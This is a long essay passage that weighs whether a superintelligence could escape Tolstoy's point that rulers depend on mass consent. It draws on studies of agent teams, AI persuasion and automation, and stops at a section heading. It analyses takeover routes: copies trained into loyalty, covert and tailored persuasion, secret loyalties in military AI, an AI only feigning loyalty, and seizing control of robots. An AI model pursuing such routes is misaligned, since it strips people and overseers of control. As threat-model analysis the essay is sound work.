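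Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, all with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by between 39 and 70 per cent. Agents that worked separately and unchecked amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work.

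Part of the loss came from the fixed budget, which gave each member of a team less computing power than an agent working alone. A superintelligence could buy more chips, but it would still have to see how one step of a plan turned out before taking the next.

Programming shows the difficulty well because programmers work on the same code. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents that each added one feature to the same software succeeded less often than a single agent that added both. The success rate fell further as teams grew, from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

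One reason is that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. A team of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for eight agents and almost 50 million for 10,000. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave software projects to teams of 1 to 32 agents that all ran on one model. They counted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. This measure is crude because it ignores the quality of the software, but it suggests that larger teams spent a growing share of their effort on coordination.

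Yet a team of about 10,000 agents has since solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents, all running on one unreleased model, proved that the equations can break down in this way. The work took 88 hours, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

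That comes to roughly 48,000 tokens per message, the length of a short novel. If the 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about three an hour. So they mostly worked alone and reported occasionally, which is probably why the 50 million possible conversations did not overwhelm them. The agents were also cheap compared with an army. The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the roughly 300 billion tokens from OpenAI's attempts on several problems would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million.

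During the run, OpenAI finished training a better version of the model and moved the agents onto it, whereas no general has ever replaced the minds of all his soldiers during a campaign.

People were still at the tip of this cone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who chose the problems and told different groups to try different approaches. After about 100 agents solved a related problem on the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. It is unclear how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI did not report how 100 agents, or one, would have done on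 Navier–Stokes with the same model.

### Why a proof is easier to divide than a war

Proving theorems suits a large team because a proof can be checked without trusting the agent that wrote it. OpenAI's agents could fail thousands of times and waste only computing time. Once they had an argument that seemed to work, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

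Suppose that each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99 per cent, and the checker will find it. But if 10,000 officers each make one decision in a war, and each decision has the same independent chance of causing a disaster, then a disaster is just as likely. Whether large numbers help therefore depends on whether the outcome is decided by a single success or a single failure.

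Mathematicians can also divide a proof into smaller statements, called lemmas, and a lemma stays true whatever happens elsewhere in the proof. The parts of a war, however, depend on each other. A regiment in a strong position may be in a hopeless one ten minutes later because the regiment beside it has retreated. Similarly, how much steel a factory should make depends on what every other factory is doing and on what customers will want next year.

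OpenAI could even tell some groups to prove that the equations of fluid flow never break down and others to prove that they do. An army cannot both attack and retreat to see which works better. After a campaign, its commanders know whether they won, but not whether another plan would have won sooner. The equations also stay the same when somebody studies them, whereas an enemy or a market changes.

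Some of the work in a war resembles mathematics in that answers are much easier to check than to find. Examples include breaking a cipher, designing a bridge and finding a faster timetable for supply trains. Copies would give a superintelligence an enormous advantage in this work, but they would help much less in deciding whether to invade Russia.

### How many independent judges the copies amount to

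When nobody can check an answer, one substitute is to ask many judges and take a vote, but this works less well when the judges are copies of one mind, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 10,000 judges made their mistakes independently and each was right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would almost certainly be right.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation *r* between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Suppose that each judge's error has variance *s*² and that every pair of judges has the same correlation. The average of *N* judges then has variance

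(*s*²/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

An average of *M* independent judges would have variance *s*²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

With 10,000 copies and a correlation of 0.2, *M* is 10,000/2,000.8, or about 5. Adding more copies barely raises *M*, because it can never exceed 1/*r*, so even a million copies would count as about five judges.

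Recent measurements suggest that 0.2 is, if anything, too low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two answers was better.

| Judges | Number | Average correlation | Independent judges they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
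| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models, each prompted in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. Human panels did better and were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

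Those were all different models, and copies of one model should be more alike. Hossain and colleagues also tested two versions of a model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The two versions' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. With correlations that high, any number of near-copies is equivalent to fewer than three independent judges, and exact copies are probably equivalent to even fewer.

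Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, and the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested fit this pattern. Perhaps good models get all the easy questions right, so their errors fall on the same hard ones.

But more accurate models have fewer errors to share. If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept a given false claim with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20 per cent and *r* is 0.36, this probability is 9.8 per cent. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2 per cent, while halving *p* instead reduces it to 4.2 per cent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same in practice. Pairing models from different families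 lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. A superintelligence that was rarely wrong would therefore lose little by having copies that erred together, except that a unanimous vote would give it false confidence on the few questions it got wrong.

A superintelligence might also make its copies think differently. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Giving agents different personas also helped, raising one eight-agent team's score on school mathematics problems from 75.4 to 85.7 per cent. But Hossain and colleagues found that prompting judges in different styles did not make their errors more independent. Those prompts changed only how a judge compared the answers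 and gave a verdict, so copies may need instructions that make them reason differently, as OpenAI tried to do with its groups.

The same formula applies to obedience. If the thousand soldiers each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing to march, a correlation of 0.2 between their decisions would leave the average at 50 refusals but raise the standard deviation from about 7 to about 98, so on some days hardly anyone would refuse and on others hundreds would. An army of perfectly correlated copies would have a 5 per cent chance of refusing all at once. An enemy who found a message that could turn one copy could send it to all of them, whereas Napoleon's soldiers were too different from one another for any single argument to work on everybody.

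### What copies in different places can learn

The models in these studies all judged the same questions from the same text. Copies in different places would see different things, so their errors should be less correlated, and they would be useful even if their judgement were identical. Ten thousand copies that each interviewed 60 soldiers could question an army of 600,000 and count the corporals willing to serve a second term.

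Averaging the copies' estimates reduces chance errors but not shared ones. Suppose that each copy's estimate of the army's morale is off by about 10 points at random, and also 3 points too high because soldiers exaggerate their enthusiasm and every copy believes them. Averaging 10,000 estimates reduces the random error to 0.1 points but leaves the 3-point error unchanged. To find that error, the superintelligence would need a different kind of evidence, such as how many soldiers had deserted.

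Whoever decides must also receive the facts and understand them. *ToMAS* (2026), a test of how well AI agents keep track of what other agents know, notes that agents often fail to combine the information each of them holds, even when they exchange messages successfully. Human organisations have the same problem, and intelligence agencies have missed attacks when different offices held different parts of the warning. A superintelligence would probably be much better at combining information, since it could read every report and knows how the copies that wrote them think.

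### Obedience inside the organisation

Suitably trained copies of one model could remove most of a leader's dependence on subordinates. The copies would still have to consent in the sense that matters to Tolstoy's argument, since each would act only if willing. But the leader would not have to win over each copy separately, through pay, fear or years in barracks, because training one model would make every copy willing. If power comes from getting many people to work together, as Patel argues, a superintelligence with a million loyal copies would already have a good deal of it.

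The advantage depends on the copies having a common goal, and the o3 experiment shows that developers can fail to produce one. Copies would also replace only some of the people in an organisation. They could do the work of officers, clerks and engineers, but software can't carry a rifle or unload a lorry.

Copies would also not make anyone outside the organisation obey. If every man in the army that entered Moscow had been another Napoleon, the army would have had no deserters and no misunderstood orders. But it would still have waited in vain for Alexander to ask for peace and depended on Russian peasants to sell it hay. Copies of a superintelligence would likewise need chips and electricity from companies that employ people, and any business they ran would need customers. They might also face other AIs with different aims. Tolstoy's millions include these outsiders, and a superintelligence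 may still have to persuade them even if all its subordinates are copies of itself.

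## Persuading people on a large scale

An AI that needs the cooperation of people outside its own organisation can try to persuade them to want what it wants. If it succeeded, Tolstoy's third premise would still be true, since millions of people would still have to consent, but the need for their consent would no longer be an obstacle.

How much this helps depends on what the persuader wants. Shifting average opinion by a few points rarely decides the outcome, because a government can fight an unpopular war or avoid a popular one. Elections are an exception. George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, in 2000 by 537 votes out of about six million, so one voter in ten thousand could have changed the result by switching sides. But whoever wins still has to get officials and soldiers to act.

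Getting many people to act together at a chosen time is much harder. Napoleon needed 600,000 men to march in the summer of 1812, and the same number of volunteers spread over twenty years would have been useless to him. Anyone who could get that many people to consent on demand would refute Tolstoy's premise that no leader has such power.

A superintelligence that won over a few people in key posts would not need to persuade millions, because the millions would go on obeying their usual superiors. Tolstoy mentions palace revolutions in which "sometimes only two or three people take part". He uses them against the theory that rulers carry the will of the people, but they are also awkward for his own view, because they show that a few people can decide whom everyone else obeys.

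### What a conversation does to opinion

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure average opinion. Three of the main studies share a lead author, Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the AI's side, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

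Feelings about well-known politicians are harder to shift. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments that David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. It most affected people who opposed its candidate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, they moved by roughly two to four points out of 100, which seldom changed how they planned to vote. The team found similar effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

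AI systems are already better at persuading people than skilled humans are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations with strangers about British policies. In most of the groups, the best performers could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
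|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best entrants in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after eight hours of coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | – | about 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Even so, no individual debater, tournament entrant or member of the public did better than the AI's average.

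The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The accuracy of the claims made little difference to how well they persuaded.

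A superintelligence could not extend this advantage very far, because people have to read everything it writes. Six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, which is half of the typical 14-minute conversation. Twice as many words would leave no time to answer. To be more persuasive, a superintelligence would need better arguments, or a better sense of which argument suits whom. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is. In the 2025 study, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so skill at persuasion can improve without a bigger model.

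Most of the change also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The same shift on an attitude scale can convert many people or none, depending on how many were already close to the line between opposing and supporting. Suppose that everybody moves up by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. If opinions were spread evenly, about 10 per cent of people would change sides. If everyone had started at 45, all of them would, and if half had started at 10 and half at 90, nobody would. On British policy questions, many people are probably close to the line, since 48 per cent of those who opposed the AI's position supported it by the end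 of the conversation. Human persuaders won over between 24 and 34 per cent. Far fewer people are close to the line in their views of American presidential candidates.

### From opinion to action

A leader needs people to act, and changing their opinions doesn't reliably make them do so. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked AI models to persuade 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

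The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and across the conditions in each experiment the two effects were almost unrelated. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

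Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. The same researchers also offered participants a dull task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the cause. The conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded.

Donations were easier to influence. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, more than three times the 7 pence that canvassers from a professional fundraising firm achieved. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another pound, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations.

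Giving twenty-one pence from an unexpected bonus is a much smaller commitment than marching to Moscow. A recruiter could build up to the larger commitment over several conversations, since someone who signs a petition may later come to meetings and eventually join. But the person would have to agree again at each step, and the experiments cover only the first.

### The people who did not go on crusade

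Tolstoy would probably say that the AI had found people who were ready to sign. In chapter 4 of the Second Epilogue, he recalls that crowds of vagrants followed Peter the Hermit, a wandering preacher, towards Jerusalem without any real leaders. Later, popes, kings and knights urged people towards the clear goal of freeing the Holy Land, but the people did not go because, Tolstoy says, the "unknown cause" that had moved them before no longer existed. He is just as doubtful about the power of ideas, and asks how a book, Rousseau's *Le Contrat Social*, could have made Frenchmen drown one another.

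As it stands, the explanation is circular, because Tolstoy offers no way to tell whether the unknown cause was present except by whether people went. The later preachers may instead have been worse at preaching or had a worse message.

Historical examples only partly support Tolstoy. In 1146, half a century after Peter the Hermit, the abbot Bernard of Clairvaux preached a new crusade across France and Germany. King Conrad III of Germany declined to join at first, but changed his mind after hearing Bernard preach that December and led an army east the following spring. Bernard's preaching does seem to have mattered here. In 1464 Pope Pius II, one of the most celebrated orators of his day, travelled to Ancona to lead a crusade against the Ottomans, but hardly any of the princes he had summoned came, and he died there.

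Pius was asking people to join a crusade after three centuries of heavy defeats. Part of Tolstoy's unknown cause may therefore simply have been people's estimate of whether a crusade would succeed. Better wording could have done little to change that estimate, but a victory could have changed it a lot. A superintelligence that could improve a plan's chances of success would have a means of persuasion that Pius lacked. People's consent would still not guarantee the result, since Bernard got the army he wanted and the Turks destroyed most of it in Anatolia.

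The modern experiments test Tolstoy's claim better than the Crusades do, because researchers randomly assigned people to the persuasive conversation or a control group. Both groups lived in the same country in the same week, so any unknown cause acted on both. If 20 more people in every hundred sign after talking to the AI than in the control group, the conversation caused the difference. Random assignment also answers the objection that some of many appeals are bound to match what happens, as some of the opinions of men hauling a log are.

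So persuasion has an effect of its own and isn't just a sign of where people were already going. But the evidence on action partly supports Tolstoy, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised. This may limit persuasion less than it seems to, because an army the size of Napoleon's needs only one person in a hundred in a country of 60 million, and few causes have no sympathisers.

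### Getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps, both necessary for persuasion. Most experiments ensure that people receive the message by paying them to take part, but in ordinary life attention is scarce.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

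Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the open conversation moved it by 0.49. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. The covert campaign raised support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation raised it by 21. The 21-point gain looks large partly because neutral answers counted as no, so anyone who moved from neutral to mildly in favour counted as a new yes.

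The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Lack of exposure only partly explained its weak effect. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, because a passing remark in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than ten minutes of argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

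A company that wanted a larger effect would have to push harder, which would make it easier to catch. A superintelligence would face the same trade-off, though it might find better opportunities. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that AI will affect election results much in the near future and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

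Weakening people's convictions may be easier than strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which AI conversations reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those beliefs had no visible effect. Persuasion could then be more useful to an agent for disrupting other people's plans than for carrying out its own. For example, the agent might be able to stop an army just by spreading doubt, without creating the conviction needed to raise one.

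### Distrust and rival persuaders

Knowing that a machine wrote a message does not seem to protect people much from being persuaded by it. In an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, described in Hedrih's (2026) *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, labels did not affect how much the messages changed participants' views, although most participants believed the labels. Knowing may even make people more receptive. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to the opposing side when they thought an AI was presenting it.

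Making people suspicious of the AI's motives works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that people can instruct AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that such systems may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about half. This is another case of people behaving differently once they know what someone expects of them. But nobody has shown that the protection lasts, or that it would work against an AI that had prepared for it.

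Rival persuaders may be a stronger limit. The Russian peasants of 1812 heard from their priests and landlords as well as from Napoleon, and a superintelligence would also have opponents, who would argue back with their own AI systems. Those systems could be much less intelligent. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had a second program choose the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. If a leading AI moves someone 13 points one way, a weaker rival moves them 9 points back, and the effects add up, the net shift is 4 points. As long as the listener's time and patience set the limit, a much more intelligent persuader will not be much more effective than a fairly good one.

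A rival AI can counter a persuader only if it reaches the same person. Most people will not consult several AI systems before making up their minds, and the company that runs their usual one can decide which positions it argues for. People might also shut out rivals deliberately. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that fear of manipulation by a different AI could lead people to admit only content that matches their ideology. This would protect them from hostile persuaders but not from the AI they trusted.

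### Private conversations with a billion people

More than a billion people already use AI, so a superintelligence that ran a popular assistant would not have to build an audience. It could talk to all of them at once, each in private. In the 2025 study, talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

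Tailoring the argument to each person has added surprisingly little so far. Giving models information such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for holding a view added about 0.4 points in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But a few facts from a survey reveal little about a person. An assistant that had read someone's letters for five years could tailor its arguments to what they feared and whom they admired, and adjust its approach based on what had worked in each conversation.

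Privacy also lets a persuader promise different things to different people. Napoleon's proclamations had to suit everyone who might read them, whereas an AI could tell landowners that the war would protect their estates and tell peasants that it would break them up. The deception would last only until the two groups told each other what they had been promised. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking what a chatbot tells different users.

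Private conversation is poorly suited to getting people to act together, because someone who will strike only if others do needs to know what the others have heard. People listening to a public broadcast, such as Hirohito's in 1945, know that others are hearing it too, but a private chat doesn't give them that knowledge. An AI could get round this by collecting conditional promises. It might ask each worker how many others would have to join before they would strike, and give the signal once it had a group large enough to meet every member's condition. This would address the problem that kept Napoleon's corporals from refusing together. It would work only if people trusted the count and kept their word, and the experiments so far have measured people one at a time.

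Winning over officials is a different problem, because averages from thousands of strangers are little help in predicting how one particular person will respond. A plan that needs several specific officials to agree is also fragile, for the same reason as a plan that needs 50 specific people. Officials also have more reason than paid volunteers to expect manipulation, and more to lose by changing their minds.

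On the other hand, a superintelligence would have more than 14 minutes. It could spend years being useful to one minister and earn the kind of trust that the strangers in these experiments had no time to build. It could also choose, from a hundred officials with the necessary authority, the one already most inclined to agree, and the others might never know it had considered them.

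## Direct control of machines and infrastructure

A minister's opinion matters to a superintelligence only if its plan depends on the minister's cooperation. If machines could do the work of officials, soldiers and labourers, the superintelligence would not have to persuade any of them.

In chapter 4 of the Second Epilogue, Tolstoy writes that a ruler's power over millions cannot be "the direct physical power of a strong man over a weak one", like the power of Hercules. He gives no reason, presumably because he thought it obvious that one man cannot overpower six hundred thousand. But an agent that could do an army's work by itself would have the kind of power he excluded, and the premise about consent would not apply to it.

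A superintelligence would escape Tolstoy's premise if it could do the work itself, without workers. The strength to coerce people would not be enough. Tolstoy has in mind "the application or threat of physical force", and a threat still leaves the other person to decide. Hercules could strangle a farmer, but he could not make the farmer plough if the farmer would rather die. A ruler who relies on threats therefore depends on consent, if consent includes giving in out of fear. But in the myth, Hercules cleaned the Augean stables in a day by turning two rivers through them, a job for which a king would have needed hundreds of men with shovels.

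### Replacing the people whom rulers need

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts, like La Boétie and Hume, from the point that rulers depend on other people, which spreads power through society. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers whom even dictators need, and that someone could make the AI systems loyal to a single person.

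A ruler could use such a workforce to carry out orders that human subordinates would refuse. A general strike might achieve nothing, because machines would do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could also replace the allies who had helped in the coup, and would then owe nobody anything.

They describe several ways to get control of an automated army without any soldier's agreement. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI systems obey the head of state's orders. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Hackers could seize machines already in service, which would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and they shared the same flaws. A company with automated factories could secretly build its own force.

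Davidson developed the argument in an interview that August, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He cited a military coup in Ghana after which widespread discontent led the new rulers to hand power back to a more democratic government. The rulers could not run the country without everyone else's cooperation, and Davidson argued that AI might make that cooperation unnecessary.

Davidson also drew on *Seizing Power*, a book in which Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen, so they try to join the winning side. Plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have won, and if nobody contradicts them, the soldiers join them and the coup succeeds. Davidson concluded that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of only 10 per cent of the military AI systems, if the other 90 per cent did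 nothing in a crisis.

This answers the objection that no country will automate its entire army soon. But it depends on the other 90 per cent staying passive, which seems less likely if they are human. On Singh's account, soldiers hold back partly because they do not want to kill other soldiers, and they may not feel the same reluctance to shoot at robots outside their parliament.

Forethought accepts the objection that present AI could not do this, and makes its argument conditional on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. A superintelligence would meet that condition by definition. The argument also requires governments and armies to hand their work to machines, which is more doubtful, although Forethought expects military competition to push armies to do so.

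Machines may also be less obedient than the argument assumes. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, warns that complex AI systems are unpredictable and can be hacked and manipulated. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when they controlled the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the real rates would be lower. Still, a dictator who replaced human soldiers, who might refuse an order, with machines like these would risk having the order misunderstood. Greater intelligence should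 reduce such misunderstandings.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about people who use AI to take power. Most of their reasoning also applies to an AI acting for itself, because a machine that replaces a soldier makes the soldier's refusal irrelevant, whoever controls the machine. An AI acting for itself would also have an advantage over a human dictator, since it would have to trust only its copies. A dictator who replaces everybody with AI still depends on that AI to obey. Forethought allows that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on a system that was only pretending to be loyal, and later lose power to it.

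A superintelligence would have more trouble than a president getting the machines. A president can order an army to buy robots and can legally demand their obedience. An AI has no such authority, so it would have to steal control of robots, build its own, or be so useful that people gave it some.

### The invasion of 1812 with machines

One way to judge how far this has progressed is to ask how much of what Napoleon needed people to do in 1812 could now be done by machines.

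| What the invasion needed | What machines can do in 2026 | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Marching to Moscow and holding it | Cover the distance by road or air in a day or two | Searching buildings and controlling a city |
| Firing the guns | Find, follow and hit a target | Loading and repair, and in most armies the decision to fire |
| Carrying supplies | Drive lorries on some routes and take small loads to the front | Loading, unloading, bad roads and repairs |
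| Making weapons | Do much of the cutting, welding and assembly | Mining, moving parts about and fixing the machines |
| Growing food | Steer tractors and harvesters | Much of the rest, though an army of machines would not eat |

Firing is the task closest to being automated. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had taken a Russian position and captured the soldiers in it using only drones and ground robots, with no infantry. People steered the machines from a safe distance, so humans still made the decisions. But some drones can already follow a target by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. People stay in charge mostly because of policy. According to Forethought, armies in 2025 designed their AI systems only to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for obeying the law. A superintelligence that controlled the software could ignore that policy.

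Handling objects is harder for a machine than shooting at them. Google DeepMind's best-known result comes from a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced in November. Humanoid robots on working production lines in Hungary and Germany took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. The trial was a proof of concept, and a Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how fast they worked or how long the trial lasted.

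A success rate of 96 per cent is high enough to replace most of the workers but not all of them, because somebody has to catch the mistakes. If a car needs 20 brackets and each is right 96 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will be right in only 44 per cent of cars. A factory might be able to dismiss 24 of its 25 sorters and still have to stop the line whenever the last one went home.

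The same model does worse at less orderly tasks. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives success rates of 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid, 75 per cent for taking down a hanging cup and 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored zero on the toolbox and dustpan tasks.

General-purpose AI models can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulated test, in which four leading general-purpose models did better than specialised robot controllers at following instructions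 and understanding space. All four did worse than one specialised controller at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Simulated motors don't wear out, so these tests measure how well a model controls a robot much better than they measure the robot's hardware.

These results will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent in the three months to November 2026. Robots are still slow, and most tasks that involve real robots remain unsolved. But if the recent pace continued, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year, at about $12 a task.

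How much a superintelligence could do with existing robots depends on whether they are limited more by their software or their hardware. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem. If so, a superintelligence could make thousands of clumsy robots useful by taking control of them. Lee thinks that robots lack anything close to a human hand, with its many touch sensors and precise movements, and that they wear out too quickly and cost too much to repair. If he is right, a superintelligence could design a better hand but would still need somebody to build it.

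Robots do not need the bread in the last line of the table, but they do need electricity, chips and spare parts, which take a great many people to produce. Cotra guesses that keeping the present population of AI systems running requires tens of millions of people, counting those who mine the materials, make the chips, run the power stations and maintain the data centres. That is many times the number who marched with Napoleon, so by this measure AI in 2026 depends on people's work at least as much as any emperor did.

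Chipmaking is an example of why a superintelligence could not easily take over these jobs. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know unwritten details about a particular machine, such as which settings prevent a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error, badly at first. Both could be right, because a mind that learned ten times faster than human engineers would still need years to do what took them decades.

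### Disrupting infrastructure and running it

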